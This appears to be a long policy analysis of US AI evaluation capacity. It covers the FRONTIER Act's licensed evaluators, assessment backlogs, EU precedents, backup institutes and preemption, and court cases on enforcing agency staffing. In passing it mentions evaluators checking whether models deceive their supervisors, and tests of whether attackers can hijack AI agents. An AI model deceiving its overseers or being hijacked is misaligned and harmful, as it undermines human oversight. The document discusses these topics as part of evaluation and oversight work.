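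The draft also departs from Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access to models. Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, answered critics by promising to make clearer that states could regulate evaluators' standards. The draft does improve on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors on a continuing basis and giving them better access to information. Bullock praises both changes in a quotation in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

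Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed going further by placing evaluators inside the companies. In September, he suggested that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would provide desks, badges and laptops. Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that included evaluators inside labs.

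Such a team would not have to negotiate access for each new model, and it might hear about a problem long before the next six-monthly report was due. But a team that works full time at one company cannot help when another team is overwhelmed. Its members may also come to see the developer's staff as colleagues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant for a similar reason, and AI evaluators might need to move much sooner.

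### Who can do the work now

There are few evaluators, and they specialize. METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, mainly tests how well AI agents can carry out long tasks on their own. It relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for evaluations. Apollo Research in London looks for signs that models deceive the people supervising them, and has combined grants with paid work for developers. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause a pandemic, and depends largely on philanthropy. Irregular, a security company that had raised $80 million from investors by September 2025, sells testing to developers.

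None of these groups covers everything an IVO would have to assess. Larger companies could expand faster, but they may have conflicts of interest. Scale AI, which produced a chemistry test with the government's center, sold a 49 percent stake to Meta in 2025. Meta develops its own AI models, so Scale would have trouble proving its independence from the industry. METR accepts free use of models from developers, which might raise the same objection if the Under Secretary interpreted independence strictly. That could exclude one of the most experienced evaluators.

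Access has mostly depended on what developers choose to offer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, after allowing months for an earlier one. The FRONTIER Act would improve access by requiring a very large developer to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would have to describe any important limits in its report.

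Many evaluators depend on grants, which rarely pay for capacity between projects. Adan and colleagues conclude that project funding can produce good individual evaluations but is poorly suited to maintaining permanent capacity. None of their twelve African projects documented a combination of its own computing resources, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's national institute had the team and mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computers. None of the projects documented access to unreleased models either, so their findings came too late to influence a release.

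The study includes little directly about METR or Apollo, which are better funded and sometimes test models before release. But the same problem can affect any evaluator funded one project at a time. If a grant ends in March and the next model arrives in June, the specialists may have taken other jobs. A legal duty to retain an evaluator would help only if the contracts also paid for the months between projects.

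### When a mandate creates a backlog

A simple calculation shows how quickly demand can exceed supply. All of these numbers are assumptions:

- Five developers need assessments.
- One team takes eight weeks to complete an assessment.
- Each team spends 40 weeks a year on assessments and the rest on leave, training and building new tests.
- Three qualified teams exist, so together they can complete 15 assessments a year.

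| What the law requires | Assessments due each year | Teams needed | Unfinished after a year with three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report every six months, the FRONTIER Act's minimum | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| An assessment of every major release, with four releases per developer | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| The same, with six releases per developer | 30 | 6 | 15 |
| Four releases per developer, but 12 weeks per assessment | 20 | 6 | 10 |

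With four releases per developer and eight-week assessments, a model arriving at the end of the first year would have five others ahead of it, and three teams would need about four months to clear them. At the end of the second year, the wait would be about eight months, and it would keep growing until someone trained a fourth team.

Four teams could handle the yearly total, but developers do not submit models evenly through the year. If all five developers submitted a model in the same week, the fifth assessment would start eight weeks late. Some spare capacity is therefore necessary even when yearly supply matches yearly demand.

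Three teams could complete the FRONTIER Act's minimum of ten routine assessments a year and five extra ones. The Under Secretary could quickly use up the extra five, because the bill allows additional assessments after an incident or a substantial change to a model. If each team belonged to a different IVO and one IVO lost its license, the other two teams could complete only the routine assessments.

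### Stopping, waiving or extending

A law that required an assessment before every release would need a rule for the five models left over after the first year.

If developers had to wait for assessments, they would have a strong reason to pay for more evaluators, because each month of delay would cost them sales. They would also have a reason to demand shorter assessments. Customers would wait longer for useful models, and some of the delayed models might be safer than the ones they would replace.

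If the government waived the rule, five models would reach the public without an assessment. An automatic waiver is especially risky because a company with a worrying model could submit it when the evaluators were busiest and release it once the deadline passed. Gottheimer's bill has this weakness, although the National Security Agency could put the most dangerous models first.

If the government instead extended the deadline, all 20 models could go on sale while the evaluators tried to catch up. With only three teams, they would fall further behind, and a six-month extension would end with seven or eight assessments outstanding instead of five. Extending a deadline makes sense only if more evaluators become available in the meantime or companies must meet some conditions while they wait.

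### Medical devices in the European Union

European lawmakers faced this choice over medical devices. Before selling most devices that carry more than minimal risk, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", an assessor that a national government has designated. Manufacturers choose and pay the assessor. A German notified body had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The scandal helped persuade the EU to adopt much stricter rules in 2017.

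Those rules increased the work and reduced the number of organizations able to do it, because every notified body had to qualify again under tougher standards. More than 20,000 existing certificates were due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022, the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates, and they estimated that the total issued might reach about 7,000 by the deadline. Some manufacturers would have dropped old products anyway, but hospitals still faced a serious risk of losing devices they needed.

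In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. The European Commission gave the risk of shortages as the main reason, which it blamed on the limited capacity of notified bodies and also on manufacturers that had not prepared properly.

To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by that September. The device had to keep meeting the old rules, with no significant design changes and no unacceptable risk to health. New devices did not qualify and needed a certificate under the new rules before going on sale.

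The extension kept products available and gave the notified bodies time to grow. There were 36 under the new device rules when the Commission proposed the extension, and around 50 by 2025. But companies that had hurried to meet the original deadline gained little by doing so. For diagnostic products such as blood tests, which a separate regulation covers, the EU extended deadlines in 2022 and again in 2024. Manufacturers may reasonably expect another extension whenever enough of them are late.

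Congress could copy the distinction between old and new products. During a shortage of IVOs, a developer could continue to offer models already in use if it had applied to every licensed IVO and made no major changes to the models. A more capable model would have to wait. The comparison has limits, because most of the older devices had already passed one assessment and been in medical use for years, while an AI model might have been on sale for only three months and never been examined by an IVO.

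### The delayed duties for high-risk AI

The EU has also postponed its AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and member states agreed in 2026 to move the start date from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they moved it from August 2027 to August 2028.

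The Commission's official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that many countries had been slow to designate the authorities and assessors who would apply the rules. Without standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply, at considerable cost. Digital rights groups objected that the delay left people unprotected from systems already making decisions about them.

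A shortage of assessors was only part of the problem. Companies can assess most high-risk systems themselves, and outside assessors matter mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in regulated products. An AI-based medical device may well need assessment by a notified body. These bodies were already overloaded, and now they must understand AI as well.

The Commission originally wanted the duties to begin once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on the later dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. The FRONTIER Act also ties its duty to readiness, which it defines as an IVO having a license, but it sets no final date. Congress could add one, perhaps two years after enactment, and require the Commerce Department's own testers to assess any developer that every licensed IVO had turned away. The department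 would then need enough money and staff to do that work at short notice.

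## Spreading capacity across several institutions

Reserve funds, succession rules and readiness drills all try to keep one institution working. With redundancy, several institutions can do the same task, so another takes over when one fails. For example, the Commerce Department's own testers could stand in for a missing private evaluator, unless a government shutdown had furloughed them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts redundancy as part of institutional resilience, along with diversity among institutions and the absence of any single point of failure.

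Redundancy has a drawback, which the same paper illustrates with the software that American courts use to predict reoffending. States choose their software separately, so one faulty product cannot distort sentencing across the country. But nobody monitors the software nationally, and the states do not share data on how well it performs.

### Failures must be independent

Suppose each institution has a 10 percent chance of being out of action when a model urgently needs testing. With two institutions, the chance that both are out is 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), and with three, the chance that all are out is 0.1 percent. These figures hold only if the failures are independent, meaning that whatever stops one institution does not make the others more likely to stop.

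In the table, each institution still has a 10 percent chance of failing, but part of that risk comes from a cause they all share. The percentages are assumptions chosen to show the effect of shared risk.

| What the institutions share | Chance that it fails | Two institutions both out | Three institutions all out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| A funder | 2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
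| A pool of specialists | 4% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| An access agreement with a developer | 8% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

When the shared pool of specialists is available, which is 96 percent of the time, each institution has a 6.25 percent chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance that all three are out is therefore 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625³, or just over 4 percent. With a shared access agreement, all three fail 80 times as often as three independent institutions would, and adding a fourth would barely help.

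It can be hard to see from outside that several institutions depend on the same people or the same company. If a government center, a national laboratory and a nonprofit each list the same four biologists as their emergency reserve, they appear to have twelve biologists when there are only four. Among the African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, three benchmarks relied at least partly on free credits from OpenAI, so one decision by that company could have interrupted work on all three.

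A government can also spread its people too thinly. If it splits a twelve-person testing team among three agencies, it may have no team able to run a full biological evaluation.

### Who could take over from the American center

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal position of the possible substitutes. The European Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, and the office exercises the Commission's powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model, including its source code, or appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

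A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts supports the office. Under the AI Act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. The panel's members have other jobs, so it cannot replace a permanent testing team. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, 36 of them in the unit responsible for the most advanced models. The Act covers models offered in the EU, so the office might have no authority over a model released only in the United States.

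The national institutes elsewhere have to rely on developers' consent. Japan's institute operates within a government-backed information technology agency. South Korea's opened in November 2024 inside a public research institute, with plans for about 30 staff, and the country's AI Basic Act has given it a statutory basis since January 2026. But under the Act the science minister "may" operate the institute, which does not guarantee that it will continue. Singapore designated an existing university center as its institute. Canada's has no founding statute and began with C$50 million, according to Araujo and colleagues. Kenya's institute would need to borrow computers.

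The US Energy Department's national laboratories could replace part of the center's work without sending anything abroad. They have supercomputers, and scientists at the weapons laboratories hold classified knowledge that most outside evaluators are not allowed to see. In 2025 the department's nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a filter that detects conversations about making nuclear weapons. However, the laboratories cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and Congress funds both them and the center. During the 2025 shutdown the nuclear security agency furloughed about 1,400 federal employees, while the contractors who run the laboratories kept working with money left from earlier appropriations. Such leftover money helps protect AI testing from a short funding gap, but not from a decision by Congress to stop paying for it.

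### What the joint tests show

The national institutes and the EU AI Office belong to an international network, which has published three joint tests. In a November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a Meta model on three benchmarks. An exercise in February 2025 covered safety in ten languages, as well as cybersecurity, and one in July 2025 covered AI agents. In late 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Adan and colleagues had found no further published exercise by October 2026.

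They recorded what each of the ten members did.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led all or part | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

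The United States had helped lead the pilot but took no part in the July 2025 exercise, which went ahead anyway. This is fair evidence that the network can keep working after losing an important member. Losing Singapore would do more damage, because in both 2025 exercises it ran the main language or fraud tests on its own platform, wrote the instructions for human reviewers and led the analysis. Australia, France and South Korea have shown that they can run their own tests, so with preparation they could probably take over some of this work.

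Canada translated, reviewed and analyzed material but, like Kenya, has no recorded model runs. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the division of work. Canada may have agreed to specialize, and the published reports may omit some of what the smaller participants did. Still, another government could not safely rely on either institute as an emergency replacement until it had seen that institute run a complete test.

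An emergency would also require access to unreleased models, which the first two exercises did not test. The pilot and the language tests used models whose weights anyone could download, so no institute had to persuade a developer to grant access. If the American center closed three weeks before the release of a new American model, the British institute could continue under its own agreements. The Singaporean and Japanese institutes might have the skill to help, but an agreement between a developer and the Commerce Department would not entitle them to a copy of the model.

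Governments could add a backup clause to their testing agreements. If the main institute could not begin a test within ten days, the developer would give a second, named institute the same access. The two institutes would need to rehearse the handover, including setting up secure computers and getting permission to see confidential results. The EU AI Office may be the hardest substitute to include in a voluntary arrangement, even though it has the most legal power, because developers might resist naming a body whose findings can lead to fines.

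Some of the new AI offices outside this network may not be capable substitutes. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

### Tools that survive their maker

Free testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, can outlast the institute that built it. A test written in Inspect contains a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a method of scoring the answers, so a second team can repeat the test without rebuilding it. In January 2025 the American institute published Inspect versions of tests that check whether attackers can hijack an AI agent. Singapore has also released Moonshot, the platform it used in the joint exercises.

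If the British institute closed, Inspect would gradually become less useful unless somebody else maintained it, because developers change how outside software connects to their models and new agents can do things that old tests don't cover.

Teams also need people to check the scores. In the July 2025 exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on which AI model did the scoring. Without experienced staff, a team could run Inspect correctly and still publish a wrong result.

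Open tools also have to leave out sensitive material, so a public test of chemical weapons knowledge cannot include the classified steps that officials worry about most. A developer may accidentally train its next model on the published questions. A team with the software but no special access can test only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on.

Sharing one tool can undermine redundancy. In the February 2025 exercise, the automated scorer disagreed with human reviewers more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19 percent of the time in Japanese. If ten institutes relied on that scorer without human checks, all ten would make the same mistakes. They could avoid this by scoring results separately while still sharing a test format, which makes a handover easier.

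### State offices

California and New York have assigned AI oversight work to state agencies, but neither state's law requires the state to test models. California's frontier AI law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to receive developers' incident reports. New York's law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish a yearly report. California's law also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds it.

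These state offices could therefore replace a federal office that received incident reports or supervised developers, but they could not replace the federal testers. The state offices have their own budgets and answer to governors and legislatures that the president does not control. Democrats won six more governorships in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may now move faster than Congress.

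The states are not fully independent of Washington, however. An executive order of December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund and created a Justice Department task force to sue states over such laws. Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

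A president hostile to AI oversight could weaken federal and state capacity at the same time. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed requiring large developers to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

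### The dispute over preemption

Congress can go further and preempt state laws, or override them with a federal one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" that November, but *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise.

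Supporters of a single standard want to avoid duplicated and conflicting duties. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel on December 1 that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

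That figure covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the value of overriding a few laws on frontier safety. The companies that train frontier models are also not small businesses. Duplication could still do harm, because few people can assess these models. If five states each required their own audit, the same evaluators might spend months answering slightly different questions about one model.

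Opponents fear that preemption would block the states, the only level of government that has acted. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

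The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Fiefia, on the same panel as Schruers, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But the draft also authorized funding for a federal center over the same three years. The later FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date, and it authorizes no funding for the official who would take over the states' work.

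### State duties could end before federal oversight begins

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for the AI systems they buy. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal duties.

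The section would take effect as soon as the bill became law. If the president signed the bill on January 2, 2027, New York's law would have been in force for one day, and the federal rules on risk plans and evaluators could still be six months away. California's emergency office might have to stop requiring incident reports before the federal official meant to receive them had taken office.

The word "new" is ambiguous, so it is unclear how much state law the clause would override. A court could decide that it covers only duties that states adopt after the federal law, which would leave California's in place. But the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which suggests a broader reading. Developers could refuse to report to the states while the courts decided, and state legislators might see little reason to keep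 paying for an office whose powers were in doubt.

The clause would also leave a permanent gap in incident reporting. It would bar states from requiring incident reports from any company that builds or owns an AI model, but the bill itself requires reports only from developers of models above its computing threshold. A smaller company that lost control of an AI agent might not have to report it under either federal law or a state law written for AI.

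Representative Trahan's November revision would solve much of the problem by leaving in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one, an approach she calls "floor preemption". Deciding which laws are more protective might be difficult. For example, a state law that required reports within 24 hours, but only after someone was injured, would be stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, prefers a federal law that matches the strongest state protections, with courts resolving any direct conflicts.

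Congress could also make preemption depend on working federal capacity. State duties would remain in force until the Comptroller General confirmed that the Commerce Department had a staffed reporting office, had passed an unannounced drill and had licensed enough evaluators for the developers covered. If the federal office later lost its funding or staff, the state duties would resume after 30 days. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, but they would already know the state rules and would have a reason to lobby for a well-funded federal office. States would also need to keep a few trained people while federal law displaced their rules. Those people could test the AI systems that state agencies buy, which Section 9 would still allow.

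## Who can enforce a duty to maintain capacity

A law could make state duties resume automatically when a federal AI office loses its staff. If the law instead orders the office to keep its staff, someone has to make officials comply if they ignore it. US courts enforce only certain kinds of duty, and only for certain plaintiffs.

### Money without instructions

In 1978 the Indian Health Service, a federal agency, began a program for children with disabilities in the Southwest. Its staff of 11 to 16 made monthly visits to Native American communities. No law created the program or set aside money for it. The agency paid for it from a lump-sum appropriation, a single amount for a broad purpose, and regularly told Congress about the program. In August 1985, when the program was serving 426 children, the agency stopped treating them and reassigned the staff to national work.

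Children eligible for the program sued and won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Court held that an agency may divide a lump sum among its permitted uses as it thinks best, and that courts generally may not review the choice. It also held that the agency had not created a legal duty to continue the program by telling Congress about it.

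The AI testing center could lose its money in the same way. If Congress gave NIST a lump sum for its laboratories and mentioned the center's $10 million only in a committee report, NIST could probably spend the money on another laboratory without facing a successful lawsuit. Congress can prevent this by writing the amount and its purpose into the law itself.

*Second-Class Administrative Law* (Lawrence 2024) criticizes the rule for reversing the usual presumption that people harmed by arbitrary agency action can sue. It also criticizes the category of lump-sum decisions as badly defined. Lower courts still have to follow *Lincoln*.

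### Duties that are too broad

Congress told the Bureau of Land Management to manage certain land in Utah "so as not to impair" its suitability as wilderness. Environmental groups sued the bureau in 1999 for letting off-road vehicles damage the land. Although the law used the word "shall", the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the groups in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004).

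The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for suing federal agencies, lets judges compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. Its example was a law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue certain regulations. A judge could order the commission to issue them promptly but not dictate their content. The duty to protect the Utah land set a goal but let the bureau choose how to reach it. A judge enforcing that goal would have to decide whether the bureau had done enough, and could end up supervising its daily work.

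The groups also pointed to the bureau's promise, in its plan, to monitor the vehicles. The Court held that such promises are usually not binding, partly because an agency may never receive the money to carry them out. It predicted that enforcing them would lead agencies to write vaguer plans. If an AI center promised in its plan to keep six biologists but kept two, the plan alone would probably give nobody grounds to sue.

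### Who may sue

A plaintiff in federal court also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency caused and that a court order would probably remedy. A small increase in risk shared by the whole population, which might result if the government stopped testing AI models, is rarely enough. A developer that submitted a model and never received its test results would have a better claim, but it might not want the results enough to sue.

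Dismissed testers would have a clear injury, but the law sends most disputes over federal jobs to special boards. One of these, the Merit Systems Protection Board, could not decide appeals for five years because it lacked a quorum.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states, distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for its own AI systems, for example, directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but creates no enforceable right to a notice. Congress could avoid this problem by naming who may sue over a missing AI evaluation, but the Constitution would still require the plaintiff to show an injury.

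### A duty that a court could enforce

A law that told the center to "maintain adequate evaluation capacity" would probably fail the test in *Norton*, because a judge would have to decide how many testers are adequate. A more enforceable version might read:

> (a) Within 30 days after a developer delivers a model under a testing agreement, the Center shall complete the biological and cyber tests on its public list and send the developer the results. (b) On the first working day of each quarter, the Center shall publish the number of its employees who have led each kind of test in the past year. (c) If either number is below two, the Secretary shall assign qualified staff from another agency within 15 days. (d) The Secretary shall not use appropriated money to reduce either number below two. (e) A developer that does not receive its results on time may sue for an order requiring the Center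 to complete the tests.

| Clause | What a judge could order | Flexibility lost |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Tests | Complete a particular test | The center could not postpone a routine test to study a more urgent danger |
| (b) Figures | Publish the missing number | Very little |
| (c) Replacements | Assign the staff | Another agency could lose specialists during its own emergency |
| (d) Limit on cuts | Stop a layoff | The center could not easily replace these specialists with experts in a new risk |

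Even this version would not guarantee good work. A judge could order the center to finish a test but would have trouble deciding whether the center had done it well. If eight developers delivered models in the same week, the center might rush the tests to meet the deadline. Congress could let the director change the list of tests after public notice, or extend a deadline once for a published reason, but a reluctant director could use either power to do less. A judge also could not supply money that Congress had not appropriated.

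Lawsuits are also slow compared with model releases. In the consumer bureau case described below, the first major court order came 46 days after the instruction to stop work. A developer that planned to release its model three weeks after delivery would release it before clause (a) allowed a lawsuit. Courts are therefore more useful for keeping a team in place than for getting a particular evaluation done in time.

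### The consumer bureau kept many staff but did less

The Trump administration's 2025 cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is funded outside yearly appropriations, became a major test of these rules. The law requires the bureau to respond to consumer complaints, keep a complaint database, write certain reports and have an ombudsman for private student loans. But using its powers to make rules and investigate companies is optional, and its director may set the number of employees.

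On February 10, 2025, the acting director, Russell Vought, told employees to stop working unless they had approval. The bureau dismissed 215 probationary and fixed-term employees, including the ombudsman, and planned to lay off at least 80 percent of the remaining staff. On March 28, Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction, the *NTEU Order*, which required the bureau to preserve its records and reinstate the dismissed employees, specifically naming the ombudsman.

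In April an appeals court let the bureau lay off employees whom the bureau had individually judged unnecessary to its legal duties. Within days the bureau tried to dismiss 1,483 people. Jackson blocked the dismissals, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), and the appeals court then withdrew its permission.

That August, a panel of the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025). The majority accepted that the NAACP, a civil rights group, had standing because one of its members had missed out on financial advice that the bureau had promised to wildfire victims. But it held that plaintiffs could not challenge a "shutdown" that they inferred from many smaller decisions. They could sue over a particular service the bureau had failed to provide, but not over its general decline. Law & Crime reported that the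 full court later vacated this judgment, so it is not binding. Still, a court could use the same reasoning to reject a suit over an AI center that loses its testers a few at a time.

In June 2026 the full court kept the injunction and asked Jackson to consider a new plan under which the bureau would keep 556 employees. The workforce had already fallen from 1,723 to 1,174, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026). The bureau and the employees' union then agreed to pause the layoff case until the Senate confirms a new director. National Law Review's *CFPB Won't Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports* describes how about 200 regional employees left after the bureau ordered them to move to Washington that summer. The injunction did not prevent those departures, though the bureau has since dropped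 the demand, at least for now.

The bureau's capacity returned only in part. It began one public enforcement action in the year to June 2026 and closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). Jackson could keep staff in their jobs, but the law left the bureau's new leaders largely free to investigate less.

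Specific duties had some effect even before she acted. While most of the bureau's work was stopped in February 2025, its chief legal officer approved some tasks that the law required, such as publishing a benchmark mortgage rate. But employees neglected other required work, including upkeep of the complaint database.

### The Education Department lost staff while the case continued

Congress created the Education Department in 1979 and gave it duties such as distributing school aid and collecting education statistics. In March 2025 the department announced it would lay off 1,378 employees, and President Trump issued an order aimed at closing it. In its *McMahon Stay Application* (2025) to the Supreme Court, the government accepted that only Congress could abolish the department but argued that enough staff remained to do the work the law required.

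Judge Myong Joun disagreed and ordered the department on May 22 to reinstate the employees. A group of states defending the order cited his finding that the department had failed to give them preliminary figures for the next year's Title I aid, which supports disadvantaged students (Education Week (2025)). An appeals court left the order in force, but the Supreme Court suspended it on July 14 without explanation, with three justices dissenting. In September, an appeals court cited the Supreme Court's decision when it let the department resume layoffs in its civil rights office (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Can Resume Education Department Civil Rights Unit Cuts* (2025)).

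Joun later withdrew his injunction. In November 2025 the plaintiffs alleged that more than half the staff had gone and that the department had arranged to move over 100 programs to other agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Somerville Public Schools v. Trump*. The case was still open in July 2026, and no injunction required the department to bring the employees back.

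The consumer bureau still had about two-thirds of its earlier workforce in 2026, probably in large part because the injunction against cutting its staff survived. The Education Department's injunction did not survive, although the department's duties were also in statute. The plaintiffs in that case may eventually win, but by then many of the specialists will have other jobs. For an AI center, an early order to keep the staff could matter more than a final judgment.

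### Withheld money

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. The president may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while asking Congress to cancel the appropriation, but must release it if Congress does not agree. The Comptroller General can sue if the president refuses, but has done so only once, in 1975, and that case ended after the government released the money.

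Private groups may be unable to enforce the Impoundment Control Act themselves. In September 2025, days before about $4 billion in foreign aid was due to expire, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding it. The Court said in a brief preliminary order that the act probably bars private groups from bringing this kind of suit under the Administrative Procedure Act.

A current dispute over education research shows how delay alone can weaken an office. Congress gives the Education Department's research institute money that it has two years to spend. The White House budget office released some of the 2025 money more than a year late, leaving the institute a few months to spend it. In September 2026, the budget office was still withholding over $465 million for 2026, according to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026). The budget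 office had also required the institute to follow the president's order against diversity programs and to get its spending plan approved.

A judge ruled those conditions unlawful that month. The department's lawyer said it intended to spend the expiring money in time but opposed a court order requiring it to (Law360, *Ed. Dept. Says It Will Fund Research But Opposes Court Order*). The 2026 money lasts until September 30, 2027, which gives the plaintiffs another year to get it released. A testing center with funding that expires after one year would have much less time. The institute has also lost many of its employees, so the money alone would not quickly restore its research.

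Even a ruling against the government may come too late to change that year's budget. When Judge Ann Aiken ruled on the consumer bureau's funding in September, she issued no injunction for fiscal year 2026 because the year was nearly over, National Law Review reported.

### Laws that forbid a cut

Judges find it easier to stop an unlawful act than to supervise a broad duty. In *Norton*, the Supreme Court recognized that judges could set aside actions that conflicted with the Bureau of Land Management's plan but could not force the bureau to do what it had promised in the plan.

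After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the functions of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and left FEMA to decide its own staffing levels. In late 2025 department officials told FEMA to prepare a plan to cut its staff by half. Judge Susan Illston ruled the plan unlawful in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026). She ordered no specific remedy and told the two sides to discuss one.

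The department never carried out the full cut, and FEMA has rehired some of the people it let go. But more than 4,300 employees, about 17 percent of the workforce, had left in the 2025 budget year. Over 1,500 of them left through voluntary departure programs, and a ban on deliberate cuts does little to keep people who choose to leave. FEMA hired about 2,900 new employees, but Congress's auditors found that it had lost experience and institutional knowledge.

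Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on carrying out a cut. In October 2026 a federal court in California ordered the Agriculture Department to stop spending on a reorganization that would have closed offices and relocated staff. The unions that sued argued that Congress had forbidden such moves without its permission, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks 'Blatantly Illegal' Trump Effort to Restructure USDA*. The judge could stop the spending without deciding how many employees the department needed. But the order may last only as long as the current funding, which was due to run out about two months later. Congress would have to make a similar ban protecting AI testers permanent or renew it every year.

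### Auditors and Congress

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, can examine an agency's staffing and publish what it finds, but it cannot order the agency to hire anyone. After its work on FEMA, it recommended that Congress consider requiring better planning before major staffing decisions. Inspectors general can investigate from inside a department, but they also depend on others to act. The Energy Department's inspector general could only warn that readiness for nuclear tests was declining, and Congress then set a stricter deadline. A president can dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did in 2025 without the required notice.

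Congress has stronger powers but often begins by asking questions. In August 2026 it started asking why the AI testing center had stopped publishing its safety assessments, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. In November the center was still not publishing its assessments.

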